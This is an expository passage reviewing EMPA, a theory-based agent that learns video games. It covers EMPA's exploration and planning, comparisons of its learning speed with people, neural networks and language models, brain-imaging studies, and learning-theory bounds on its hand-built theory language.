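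Moving objects cause a different problem, because they make new atoms true even while the avatar stands still. EMPA subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the number of times the avatar has visited the same position, and multiplies this penalty by ten when other objects are moving. It also creates no position atoms for objects it believes to be random walkers.

### Planning modes and broken plans

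The planner has three modes, which differ in how many states they may imagine and in what counts as a good enough plan.

| Mode | Limit on imagined states | Plans it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 200, 500 or 1,000, chosen at random | Any that reaches a win, a contact goal or a subgoal |
| Long-term | 1,000, doubling after repeated failures | Any that reaches a win or a contact goal |
| Stall | 50 | Any short plan that avoids losing |

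A controller picks the mode and always starts a new game in short-term mode. If short-term planning finds no plan, the controller checks whether the agent is stuck. It counts the agent as stuck if the agent has lost twice in the same way, or if nothing but the avatar moves, so that waiting cannot help. A stuck agent switches to long-term mode. Otherwise, the agent stalls for one planning cycle and tries again. If long-term planning fails more than once from the same state, the agent restarts the level with twice the budget.

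Each of EMPA's plans includes the state it expects after every step, which it compares with what actually happens. It replans if the avatar is not where it should be, or if a dangerous object within three squares has moved unexpectedly. It ignores other errors, such as a distant spider moving the wrong way, because an agent that replanned every time a random mover surprised it would spend most of its time replanning. EMPA also waits five steps at the start of each new level to watch how things move, so that it has to replan less often.

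OPINE-World has a stricter rule, which suits its deterministic games. Any mismatch between prediction and observation ends the plan and marks the theory for repair. Courtis and colleagues therefore treat a plan to win as an experiment too, since it either succeeds or exposes an error in a part of the theory that matters for winning.

### From first contact to the door

In the Zelda run that Tsividis and colleagues trace, the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spiders. After watching the spiders for several steps, EMPA predicts their motion well enough to plan. It has not touched anything yet, so it sets contact goals for every type of object and follows whichever path the planner finds first. Within several dozen steps, it has learned that walls block the way and spiders kill. The planner now routes around the spiders towards the key and the door, which EMPA has not yet learned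 anything about.

Once the avatar picks up the key, the contact goals reset. EMPA hasn't yet learned whether the key opens walls or protects the avatar from spiders, so it touches everything again and finds that only the door behaves differently, since touching it now wins the level.

From then on, the theory includes the win condition that no doors are left and the rule that the avatar destroys a door if it holds a key. The distance term alone would now mislead the planner. Because the avatar is what removes doors, the score improves as the avatar approaches one, even if the door is still locked. Tsividis and colleagues correct for this with a hand-written rule that makes picking up an item like the key a subgoal.

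On the next level, which has a new layout, EMPA immediately plans a path to the key and then to the door. If the level also contains a bat or a scorpion, which EMPA has not encountered before, it may touch that first.

### The price in computing

Every state that the planner imagines requires a step of the game engine. A short-term search may use 500 engine steps to find a plan of ten moves, and if the second move has an unexpected result, the agent discards the rest of the plan. In long-term mode, the limit reaches 128,000 states after seven doublings. Shooting requires more steps because a projectile's effects appear only later, so the planner simulates random actions until the projectile has left the board or enough steps have passed for it to cross.

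Tsividis and colleagues measure learning speed by counting only the agent's actions, which leaves out EMPA's computing time of up to 24 hours per game. The game paused while EMPA planned, but for human players it kept running whether or not they pressed a key.

Faster hardware and better theories have not removed the problem. Courtis and colleagues gave WorldCoder, which plans by tree search, 24 hours of processor time. It mastered Sokoban levels with two boxes but ran out of time on levels with three. In their own system, the language model also writes a planner with heuristics for the particular game, and this version mastered the three-box levels. Ahmed and colleagues' TheoryCoder instead uses abstract actions, so it has to search only short stretches key press by key press.

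## Does such an agent learn as fast as people?

Tsividis and colleagues had 300 people and several artificial agents play the same 90 video games. Of the 27 base games, 17 came from the General Video Game AI competition, a contest for programs that play unfamiliar games, and the team designed the other ten to pose particular learning problems. They made variants of each base game by changing its objects, how the objects move, or how the player wins. Zelda's variants include the one with three keys, one in which the key and the door wander around the board, and one in which elves carry them and run away from the player. Each game had four to six levels with different layouts.

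Each participant played six games in random order, never two variants of the same game, so 20 people played each one. They earned $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $1 for good play. They saw only coloured blocks, as in Push Boulders, and the team discarded any game that a participant remembered playing before. People who got stuck could restart the level. After several minutes without progress, they could also give up on the game and forfeit any bonus from it.

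EMPA played each game ten times. Two deep reinforcement learning agents, Double DQN and Rainbow, played each game three times for up to a million steps. Double DQN is a version of the deep Q-network that corrects its tendency to overestimate how good an action is. Rainbow combines several improvements to the deep Q-network and learns Atari games from much less play than Double DQN.

### A score for speed and depth

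Some players win a few levels quickly and then get stuck, while others win every level slowly. Tsividis and colleagues combined speed and depth in one number, the learning efficiency:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps to completion}}$$

In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. In Butterflies, the player must catch every butterfly before the butterflies reach and hatch all the cocoons. The table gives approximate scores for both games. EMPA needed fewer than 1,000 steps in each, so its scores are lower limits. The step counts for Double DQN stop at the last level it won.

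| Game | Agent | Levels won | Steps | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | EMPA | 5 of 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Bait | Double DQN | 2 of 5 | 250,000 | 0.0000032 |
| Butterflies | EMPA | 5 of 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Butterflies | Double DQN | 4 of 5 | 20,000 | 0.00016 |

EMPA is thus more than 1,500 times as efficient as Double DQN on Bait, and about 30 times on Butterflies.

The score weights speed so heavily that finishing a game can lower it. A player who wins four of five levels in 400 steps and stops scores 0.008, more than a player who wins all five in 1,000 steps.

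### The results

In the 2021 preprint, EMPA's average efficiency was higher than people's on about two thirds of the games and lower on about a third. On 79 of the 90 games, it was between one tenth and ten times the human score. This is a generous definition of human-level learning, since an agent that takes 5,000 steps to finish a game still falls within the range if people finish it in 500.

The range looks narrower next to the neural networks' results. Double DQN was less efficient than people by a factor of more than 100 on 67 games, more than 1,000 on 45 of those, and more than 10,000 on 22. Rainbow did no better on average.

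Much of this gap follows from how these networks explore. Double DQN began by pressing only random keys, and reduced the share of random presses to 10% over its first 100,000 steps. People generally finished a game within 1,000 steps, when 99% of Double DQN's key presses were still random. Tsividis and colleagues also tried reducing the share over 1,000 and 10,000 steps, but got worse results. Rainbow collected 20,000 steps of play before it started training.

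Double DQN also had trouble applying what it had learned to new levels. It won the first four levels of Butterflies in as few as 20,000 steps, but didn't win the fifth within a million steps. The obstacles on that level are arranged slightly differently, so the habits it had learned on the earlier levels no longer worked, while people and EMPA planned a new route.

Some of EMPA's lead over people has little to do with learning. The game waited for EMPA but not for people, so EMPA could use solutions that require quick reactions. It also never overlooked an available key, whereas people sometimes neglected a useful one.

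### What happens without curiosity or planning

Tsividis and colleagues tested which parts of EMPA mattered by removing them one at a time (ablation). To test exploration, they replaced the contact goals with random key presses, reducing the share of random presses from 100% to 10% over 1,000 or 2,000 steps. The agent still built a theory from what it saw and planned to win once it knew how. It failed badly on games where the player must do several things in the right order, such as fetching a key or pushing several boxes into holes, before finding out how to win.

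Five other versions of EMPA had weaker planners, which lacked the reward for subgoals, the reward for getting closer to a target, both rewards, the pruning of familiar states, or all three. Each version failed to win any level of some games, and versions that lacked more parts failed on more games. The ablated agents failed to win a level about as often as Double DQN did. EMPA's theory is therefore of little use without good ways to gather evidence and search for plans.

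All the ablated versions kept the game-description language in which EMPA writes its theories. The ablations therefore show how much exploration and planning add to a good theory space, but not how much of EMPA's speed comes from the theory space itself.

### Which objects players touch

The team also checked whether EMPA plays the way people do. They sorted the objects in 78 games into four groups: positive objects, which give points or directly help the player win; instrumental ones, such as keys; negative ones, which kill the player or take away points or time; and neutral ones, such as walls. They measured the share of contact time each player spent on each group.

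EMPA divided its time among the four groups of objects much as people did. It matched people better than Double DQN did, especially in games where only the player moves. Double DQN spent most of its contact time on neutral objects, because there are more of them and an agent that presses random keys keeps bumping into them. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times in a whole game, while Double DQN often touched them hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

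These profiles are weak evidence that people learn by the same method as EMPA. Any player that learned after one or two deaths that red blocks kill would rarely touch them, whether or not it represented this as a rule. The only alternative in the comparison is Double DQN, which learns far more slowly, so the result mostly reflects how fast each player learns.

### Where EMPA does badly

On two of the games, Sokoban and a variant of Boulderdash, EMPA scored above zero in fewer than three of its ten runs. EMPA can easily express the rules of Sokoban, so the problem there is probably planning. A player has to think ahead because filling one hole can leave the next box stuck. In the Boulderdash variant, the player collects nine diamonds while avoiding falling boulders and two kinds of enemy. This requires long plans in a crowded game, where EMPA's simulations run slowly.

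EMPA did well on Avoid George, although it can't represent how the player wins. The player wins by keeping at least one citizen calm for 500 steps while an enemy called George annoys the citizens. EMPA can represent how the player loses, which is by having no calm citizens left. An agent that plans only to avoid losing will win if it survives all 500 steps.

Botos and colleagues later found a larger gap between EMPA and people. They tested both on seven games of the same kind, using recordings of 32 people who had played in a brain scanner. Each game had nine levels, and later levels introduced new objects and rules. EMPA had to win a level twice in a row before moving on, and the researchers applied the same rule to the human recordings. People typically needed 73 steps to win a level for the first time, compared with 312 for EMPA (both are averages of the median for each game).

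People solved 75% of the levels and EMPA 64%. A table in the same study, which seems to count levels differently, gives EMPA an average of 54%. In that table, EMPA solved only 6% of the levels in Bait and 13% in Zelda, two games it had learned about as fast as people in the original experiment. The new versions are harder because their later levels add rules from the variants and a cap on total steps ended each run. EMPA still learned in hundreds of steps, and its fourfold gap in speed would fall within the tenfold range of the original experiment. But the original finding that EMPA beats people on most games doesn't hold here.

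### Is the comparison with neural networks fair?

The deep agents had a much harder task than EMPA. Double DQN received a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, so it had to learn which pixels form an object before it could learn anything about keys and doors. EMPA received objects and collisions instead of pixels, and it started with the language the designers used to write the games. The networks started with random weights and no knowledge of games.

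Tsividis and colleagues anticipated this objection. They say they did not intend the deep agents as baselines for EMPA or as serious accounts of how people learn. These agents are not designed to capture the knowledge that people bring to a new game, so they were bound to do worse. The comparison was meant to show how much an agent could gain from having such knowledge built in. They estimate that the gain is potentially a thousandfold for this limited class of games.

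This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the comparison is unfair, but it also means that the gap measures the combined effect of object-based input, a well-matched theory language, directed exploration and planning. We can't tell from the gap how much of the gain comes from learning an explicit theory.

Later work by Botos and colleagues separates some of these factors. They replaced the image with a grid that has a separate layer for each type of object, so the network no longer had to find objects among pixels. They also searched 256 combinations of training settings for each game and corrected seven errors in the Double DQN code from a 2023 brain-imaging study by several of EMPA's creators. One error had limited random exploration to two of the six actions, and another had left the random seed unset. They documented these errors only in the 2023 code, so the errors may not have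 affected the original 90-game experiment.

With all these improvements, Double DQN still took a median of about 24,000 steps to win a Zelda level for the first time, compared with 62 for people. Pixels, poor settings and programming errors therefore can't explain most of the gap. The remaining explanations are differences in prior knowledge and exploration.

### What neural networks learn in two hours

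Neural networks have become much faster learners since the deep Q-network of 2015. Researchers now usually test learning speed on Atari 100K, a set of 26 Atari games with a limit of 100,000 actions per game. That is about 1.85 hours of play, as *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains. The score for each game is

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play}},$$

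so 0 means no better than random key presses and 1 means as good as the human reference. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5. An agent that scores 100 points therefore gets about 3.4. Because a few easy games like this would dominate an ordinary average, many papers report the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the results.

The strongest agents use several different approaches. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, also plans with a learned neural model. It was the first agent to pass the human reference score on the median game with this little data, reaching 109% of it. The 2025 paper on masked latent transformers still named EfficientZero's successor, EfficientZero V2, as the best on the benchmark.

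The Dreamer agents also learn a neural world model, but they train their policy on imagined play generated by the model. DreamerV3 reached about half the human reference on the median game. *From Observations to Events* (2026) compares an event-aware version of Dreamer with DreamerV3 on the same benchmark.

Model-free agents have also caught up. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") uses a large network, trains on each piece of experience many times, and periodically resets part of the network to avoid overfitting to early data. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) averaged five such networks' estimates of how good each action is. This raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 for a single BBF agent to 0.96, using about eight times as much computation. One network of about the same total size as the five scored only 0.72. These tests used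 a quarter of the training updates per step that work best for BBF, whose original developers had reported above-human scores.

A score near 1 means that a network plays about as well as the human reference, but not quite that it learns as fast as a person. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the human reference scores are fixed averages from the 2015 work on the deep Q-network. They come from the professional gamer in the Frostbite comparison, who had practised for about two hours. The networks therefore match this player after a similar amount of play, a large advance on the deep Q-network's 924 hours. But the reference is a single score from the end of practice, so it can't show who was ahead after ten minutes.

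Atari 100K also differs from the EMPA experiment in ways that favour networks. Its games do not require advanced exploration or memory, while many of EMPA's games give no reward until the player has completed a long sequence of steps. Its budget of 100,000 actions is a hundred times what people typically needed to finish one of EMPA's games. Developers have also refined their methods on the same 26 games since 2020, so even a network that starts with random weights benefits from what its designers learned about those games.

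### Neural networks on games like EMPA's

Botos and colleagues ran EfficientZero V2 on the same seven games they used to test EMPA, and gave it several advantages. It received the grid with one layer per object type, and for each game they chose whichever of 256 settings earned the most reward on the nine test levels. They also designed three simplified practice levels for each game to teach its basic rules before the test.

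When the researchers included practice steps in the count, EfficientZero V2 rarely got beyond the first two or three levels within 1,600 steps. They also measured how much each agent's distribution of steps to a first win differed from the human one, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means identical. EfficientZero V2 scored 3.22 and Double DQN 3.07, while EMPA scored 0.49.

If the practice steps are not counted, however, EfficientZero V2 typically needed 173 steps to win a test level for the first time, compared with EMPA's 312, and it solved 80% of the levels. It also played efficiently after its first win, taking a median of 40 steps for each further win on the same level, compared with 32 for people and 34 for EMPA. A neural model can thus learn a new level quickly if it has already practised the game's basic rules. EMPA had no such practice, but it already knew what kinds of rules a game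 could have.

Networks can also acquire such general knowledge by training on many different games before the test, an approach called meta-learning. Tsividis and colleagues mention this as one possible route to EMPA's performance. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, reported in 2023, trained on a vast range of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world, then adapted to new tasks there about as quickly as people did.

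Neither Botos and colleagues nor Tsividis and colleagues included an agent of this kind. One trained on thousands of generated VGDL games and then tested on EMPA's 90 would know roughly what sorts of rules to expect, as EMPA does, but would not have to write them as a program. Comparing it with EMPA would show what an explicit theory adds much better than comparing EMPA with a network that starts from nothing.

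## Do people themselves learn this way?

EMPA's results show that a program can learn games quickly by building an explicit theory. The comparison by Tsividis and colleagues can't settle whether people learn the same way, because two players can finish a game in the same number of steps for different reasons. Stronger tests change a game in ways that should affect some kinds of learner more than others, or look for traces of a theory in brain activity.

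### What players bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, and takes a key to a door. They made versions with the same structure and shortest path but different graphics or controls. For each version, they recruited 120 new people online, gave them arrow keys to play with, and told them nothing about the goal.

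| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
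| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

The version with plain blocks resembles the way Tsividis and colleagues showed their games. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 people who saw plain blocks did. Without pictures, people had to find out what each object was for, as EMPA does.

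Dubey and colleagues conclude that two general expectations matter more than specific knowledge such as "keys open doors". People expect visibly distinct objects to be worth exploring, and they expect things that look alike to behave alike. The figures support this ranking less firmly than they appear to, because the game versions that test these two expectations also remove other knowledge. The version with decoys also hides what the objects mean by showing them as plain blocks, and the version with unmatched platforms also has a confusing textured background. Adding decoys to the plain blocks added 3.4 minutes to players' time, and removing the resemblance between platforms added 2.9 minutes on top of the textured background. But plain blocks alone added 2.5 minutes, and the textured background alone added 2.9. All four kinds of knowledge clearly help, but their order of importance remains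 uncertain.

EMPA has both of the general expectations built in. The experiment therefore supports the starting assumptions that EMPA's designers chose, but it doesn't show that people store what they learn as rules. A neural network can also have such an expectation, without any explicit theory. As a control, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven network on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the platforms made no significant difference to it, but it needed nearly twice as many steps once similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the network's convolutional layers, which apply the same filters everywhere on the screen and so treat similar things alike.

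The version with every visual cue hidden was so hard that many people quit, and the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, since nobody could play more than 30. Yet these players still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow moves them left. In separate versions, Dubey and colleagues kept the original pictures but turned the game on its side or reversed the arrow keys. Each change raised the average time to about three minutes.

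What people already know can also mislead them. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around the two characters. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. EMPA would probably miss the hidden rewards as well, because it looks for visible objects to touch.

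### Rules about objects

People adapt to changes in a familiar task with little or no extra training, which is a clue to how they represent it. To investigate this, Pouncy, Tsividis and Gershman (2021), in *What Is the Model in Model-Based Planning?*, gave the same planner different representations of a task and compared its behaviour with people's on new grid-based video games. The choice of representation matters because a rule about objects, such as "red objects kill", carries over to a new layout, unlike a table of states.

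Pouncy's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Theory-based reinforcement learning*, reports that a model made of rules about objects and their relations fitted people's flexibility, while the task representations in several existing models failed to capture how people generalised. The planner stayed the same across models, so the differences must come from the representation. This makes the result more informative than the comparison between EMPA and Double DQN, which differ in much more than representation.

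The result still doesn't show that people think in anything like VGDL. A Python program or a set of English sentences with the same content would generalise to new layouts in the same way. A neural network that represents objects and their relations separately might do so too. Transfer between game variants can show that a learner keeps track of objects and general laws, but it gives little evidence about the notation the learner uses.

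Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, asked which theories people favour. They distinguish syntactic biases, which restrict the structure of a theory, from semantic biases, which restrict its content. VGDL imposes a syntactic bias by requiring every interaction rule to name two classes and an effect. A semantic bias might be an expectation that things that chase you are dangerous, which lets a player avoid a chaser without ever touching it. EMPA has a uniform prior, so it has to touch the chaser to learn whether it is dangerous.

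Pouncy and Gershman found that people have semantic biases as well as syntactic ones, and that a theory-based agent learned more like a person when it was given these biases. EMPA's uniform prior is therefore a poor description of people, even if its theory space is a good one. The finding doesn't show whether people use theories, because adding biases to a theory-based agent doesn't test it against a different kind of learner. The biases could come from years of everyday experience or from other video games, and an experiment on adults can't easily separate the two.

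*Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024), by researchers outside the group, describes the resemblance to human learning as promising but objects that the approach depends on a strong model of the environment.

### Looking for theories in the brain

Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, looked for theories in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 32 people while each learned six games. Botos and colleagues later compared these people's play with EMPA's. Each level lasted 60 seconds and restarted if the player won or lost sooner. Players then moved on whether or not they had won.

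Such a study is possible because EMPA's method of inference takes the player's actions as given, so it can process a recording of someone else's play and work out which theory the evidence supported at each moment. To compare these theories with brain activity, the researchers turned each one into a vector, or list of numbers, using holographic reduced representation. This gives every symbol a random vector and combines the vectors according to the structure of the theory, so that theories with many rules in common have similar vectors. If the theory vectors help predict activity in a brain region, that region may represent the theory.

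Tomov and colleagues found evidence of such representations in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They found signals of theory updating there too, as well as in the occipital cortex, which processes vision, and the fusiform gyrus, which helps recognise objects. The prefrontal representation briefly became stronger when the theory changed. An analysis of how activity in one region influences another suggested that information flowed from prefrontal to visual regions during updates.

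They interpret this as a loop in which the prefrontal cortex holds the theory and sends predictions to visual areas, which compare them with what happens on the screen and send errors back. These errors are "factored", meaning that different parts of the theory have separate errors, as in EMPA's inference.

The evidence is consistent with this loop, but other kinds of learner could produce much of it. EMPA's theory changes when something unexpected happens, which would surprise any learner that makes predictions. Surprise also tends to attract attention, which affects visual areas. The researchers controlled for which game was being played, so the prefrontal result doesn't merely reflect a difference between Zelda and Bait. But a player's goals, confidence and knowledge of the objects all change along with the inferred theory, so they are hard to separate from it.

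### Language models and the same brain scans

In 2026, Botos and colleagues reanalysed the scans of 21 of these participants to compare more models. They gave text descriptions of the same games, with coloured objects, to eight large language models that reason in text before acting, and could extract internal activity from seven. For each of the seven, they fitted a regression on two thirds of the levels to predict brain activity from the model's internal activity, then tested it on the remaining third. They did the same for EMPA's theory vectors and for two neural networks trained on the games, Double DQN and EfficientZero V2. The regressions controlled for button presses, the game and level, and elapsed time.

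In visual areas, the strongest language models' predictions correlated with the recorded signal at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best of the three baselines stayed below 0.015. The language models' correlations were roughly ten times higher than the baselines' in all six groups of brain regions, including the frontal areas where Tomov and colleagues had located the theory. On this test, EMPA's theories and the other baselines predicted brain activity about as well as a language model with random, untrained weights. The reanalysis also weakens the original comparison, because Tomov and colleagues used Double DQN as their model-free alternative, and its code contained seven errors that Botos and colleagues later corrected.

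These numbers are weaker evidence against the theory view than they appear. A correlation of 0.10 means that the model accounts for about 1% of the variation in the signal, which is normal for brain data of this kind but leaves almost everything unexplained. Botos and colleagues also point out that the theory vectors capture only EMPA's model-building, not its exploration or planning. And a theory doesn't include the positions of objects, so when a player crosses the board without learning anything, the theory vector stays the same while the visual cortex responds to every move.

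The language models' advantage doesn't seem to come from learning the rules either. Botos and colleagues found that the predictions were no better when they added hints about game mechanics to the prompt, and almost as good when they cut the history of play to a tenth of its length. They conclude that the models' activity matches how people represent the present scene, and that the method misses the signal from learning and planning. The scans therefore favour language models as a description of what players perceive, but provide little evidence about whether players hold a theory.

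Behaviour is a more direct test of learning. Botos and colleagues had the models play, giving them the whole conversation so far as memory and a prompt that described grid games in general terms. They compared each model's distribution of steps to a first win with the human distribution, on the scale where 0 means identical and EMPA scored 0.49. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people, at 0.28, and seven of the eight models came closer than EMPA.

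This measure can make a weak player look better than it is, because it counts steps only on levels the player wins. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored better than EMPA but solved only 11% of the levels, while EMPA solved 64%, the best language model 65%, and people 75%. EMPA was also more like people after the first win, as both typically needed just over 30 steps to win the same level again, while the language models needed between 45 and 88. Smaller models often repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their reasoning had included a shorter one. The larger DeepSeek models hardly ever did this.

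The theory view could still be right even if a language model learns like a person, because the model may be stating and revising rules in English. In one run that Botos and colleagues examined, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote long passages of reasoning at the start of each attempt and whenever an object did something new, and much shorter ones in between. The model also has knowledge from its training text, which could include descriptions of games like these. Botos and colleagues can't control for that knowledge, much as psychologists can't control for what an adult has learned since childhood.

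### Planning with less than the whole board

EMPA is probably least like a person when it plans, because a long search may simulate the whole board thousands of times. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) argue that this is more simulation than people can realistically do, and that people instead simulate a simplified version of the scene. In their "Just-in-Time" model, the planner builds up the simplified version while the simulation runs. Someone planning a route to a key might start with only the key and the walls, and add a spider when the imagined route comes near it. A person could therefore have a theory much like EMPA's but plan with it very differently.

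People may also avoid some planning by preparing solutions in advance. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025), by Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, proposes that people practise in imagination the tasks they could have pursued but didn't, and use the results later, a process it calls Multitask Preplay. For example, someone looking for coffee in a new neighbourhood might pass a gym and a grocery store, then find them quickly when they need to go there. A pure planner would work out the route to the gym only when it wanted to go there. Artificial agents that learned through Multitask Preplay transferred their behaviour to new worlds in Craftax, a survival game, when the same tasks tended to occur together.

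A brain-imaging study from the Gershman Lab, one of the groups behind EMPA, suggests a similar conclusion. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) reported neural evidence that people reuse strategies from earlier tasks to solve new ones. According to Harvard's news office, 38 people in Berlin played many rounds of a specially designed video game in a scanner.

Prepared solutions and reused strategies could explain why practised players act quickly without simulating much, but not what players do in the first minutes of Push Boulders, when they have no earlier solution for coloured blocks and must still find out that the red ones kill.

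## What do hand-built theory spaces buy, and what do they cost?

The experiments with EMPA did not establish how much of its speed comes from its hand-built vocabulary of missiles, chasers, keys and doors. Learning theory allows a rough estimate by relating the number of theories a learner can express to the number of examples it needs to choose among them.

### How many examples a finite space needs

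Suppose a learner has a finite set $H$ of theories. It sees $m$ examples, each consisting of a situation and what happened next, and adopts any theory in $H$ that predicts all of them correctly. Call a theory bad if it would get more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of new examples wrong. (Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerated error rate, unrelated to the two earlier uses of the letter.)

A bad theory predicts one example correctly with probability less than $1-\epsilon$. It survives $m$ independent examples with probability less than $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. Since there are at most $|H|$ bad theories, the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|\,e^{-\epsilon m}$. To keep this chance below a chosen risk $\delta$, it is enough that

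$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Tsividis and colleagues count more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible theories for a game with ten classes of object. The natural logarithm of that number is about 86.5, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $(86.5 + 3.0)/0.1$, or about 895 examples. After that many, the learner has at most a 5% chance of holding a theory that gets more than 10% of new examples wrong.

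The number is so small because it grows with the logarithm of the size of the space, so a space a thousand times larger needs only 69 more examples. The count of theories depends on what one includes. If each of the 100 ordered pairs of classes could have any one of EMPA's 14 effects or none, there would be $15^{100}$ interaction lists, or about $4 \times 10^{117}$, and the bound would still be only 2,738 examples.

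A table of states does far worse. For a player and three boulders on 100 squares, with four possible key presses, the table has about 63 million entries. It can predict 90% of randomly drawn cases only once about 90% of its entries are filled in, which takes about 144 million random examples.

The bound relies on assumptions that don't hold in games. It requires independent examples, but a player who walks 100 steps down an empty corridor learns little more than they did from the first step. It also guarantees accuracy only on the kinds of examples the learner has seen. If the avatar touches a deadly block in 1% of examples, a theory can be 90% accurate and still be wrong about what kills the avatar. The bound also requires the true theory to be in the space.

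### Why EMPA needs fewer

EMPA seeks out kinds of contact it hasn't seen yet. Its interaction rules concern pairs of classes, and one contact shows what happens to both objects, so a game with ten classes has at most 55 kinds of contact to learn about, 45 between different classes and ten between members of the same class. If contacts happened at random and every kind were equally likely, an agent would need about 250 of them on average to see all 55 kinds. An agent that seeks out new contacts needs at most 55.

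The result is also better than the bound guarantees, because one contact between two classes is enough to learn an unconditional rule that applies whenever they meet again. But the agent has to walk to each contact and repeat some when its possessions change, so 55 contacts can easily take several hundred key presses.

All this efficiency comes from the language, since EMPA's prior is uniform. A prior that favoured some theories could reduce the number of examples further. With unequal priors, the bound uses $\ln(1/P(\theta))$ instead of $\ln|H|$, where $P(\theta)$ is the prior probability of the true theory. If the prior gave the true game a probability of one in a billion, 238 examples would be enough. Pouncy and Gershman found that people seem to expect some games more than others, but EMPA treats winning by destroying every wall as just as likely as winning by reaching a door.

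EMPA's designers therefore built their knowledge of games into the list of things a theory can mention. That list suited the test games unusually well because they were VGDL programs too.

### What VGDL leaves out

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the player pushes blocks with words on them. When the blocks "rock", "is" and "flag" are in a row, every rock on the board turns into a flag. This rule involves three objects and acts at a distance, and the player can make or break it. Ahmed and colleagues used the game to show that a theory written in Python can express such rules, while one written in VGDL cannot, because VGDL lists effects only for pairs of colliding objects.

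EMPA's end conditions are equally narrow. They exclude games that the player wins by surviving, reaching a certain score, lining up four boxes or getting to the exit within 100 steps.

Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA could easily learn more types of interaction, which is probably true of new collision effects. Action at a distance would be harder to add, because much of EMPA depends on contact. If contact between two objects could change a third anywhere on the board, then with ten object classes the agent would have to consider 1,000 ordered triples of classes instead of 100 pairs. If several pairs of objects touched in the same step, it couldn't tell which contact had caused the distant change.

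### When the true rules lie outside the space

A learner can become confident in a false theory when its theory space excludes the true one. Suppose some grey blocks are doors and others are walls, so the assumption that objects of one colour behave alike is false. The avatar touches ten grey blocks, of which six stop it and four open. Under EMPA's scoring rule with an error probability of 0.01, and ignoring conditional rules for now, the theory that grey always blocks has a likelihood of $0.99^6 \times 0.01^4$, or about $9.4 \times 10^{-9}$, while the theory that grey always opens has a likelihood of about $9.6 \times 10^{-13}$.

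If these are the only two candidates, the first ends up with a posterior probability of 99.99%, although it was wrong four times out of ten. Predicting each contact by coin toss would give the same record a probability of 1 in 1,024, about 100,000 times the probability the first theory gives it. Bayes' rule only compares the available theories with each other, and their probabilities must sum to 1, so one theory can look nearly certain even when all of them are poor.

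A simple safeguard would be to include the coin toss as a candidate and to treat its success as a sign that the language is too small. EMPA has no such check. Its only repair is to add a condition about what the avatar carries, so in this example it would keep looking for an item that explains which grey blocks open.

The wrong theory space also misdirects exploration. EMPA explores only events that would distinguish between theories it can express, so it would never, for example, stand on a square for ten steps to see whether something opens. This sometimes does no harm, as in the game Avoid George, where avoiding a loss was enough to win. But Tsividis and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that match the agent's theory space less closely.

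They also point out that people, including young children, share EMPA's assumption that like objects always behave alike, yet can still learn when it turns out to be false. They suggest extending EMPA to infer subtypes within a class from inconsistent results. That would solve the problem of the grey doors but not the one in Baba Is You.

### Wider languages take longer to search

One remedy is a more expressive language, but it requires more data and much more search time. Suppose a theory consists of ten choices from a vocabulary of 20 components, which allows about $10^{13}$ theories. A vocabulary of 40 components allows 1,024 times as many. By the bound above, the learner needs only 69 more examples to choose among them, but a program that checks theories one by one takes 1,024 times as long, so a one-hour search would take about six weeks.

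The Apperception Engine uses a wider language on small problems. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) built it in *Making sense of sensory input* to explain short sequences of symbolic sensor readings, each under 300 bits. Its theories are logic programs. A static rule states what follows at the same moment, and a causal rule states what will be true at the next. In one example, two sensors, *a* and *b*, switch on and off over ten steps, with some readings missing. The engine found a theory with a third, unobserved sensor. The three sensors form a ring, and a single "off" moves one place along it at every step. Two rules account for all the readings.

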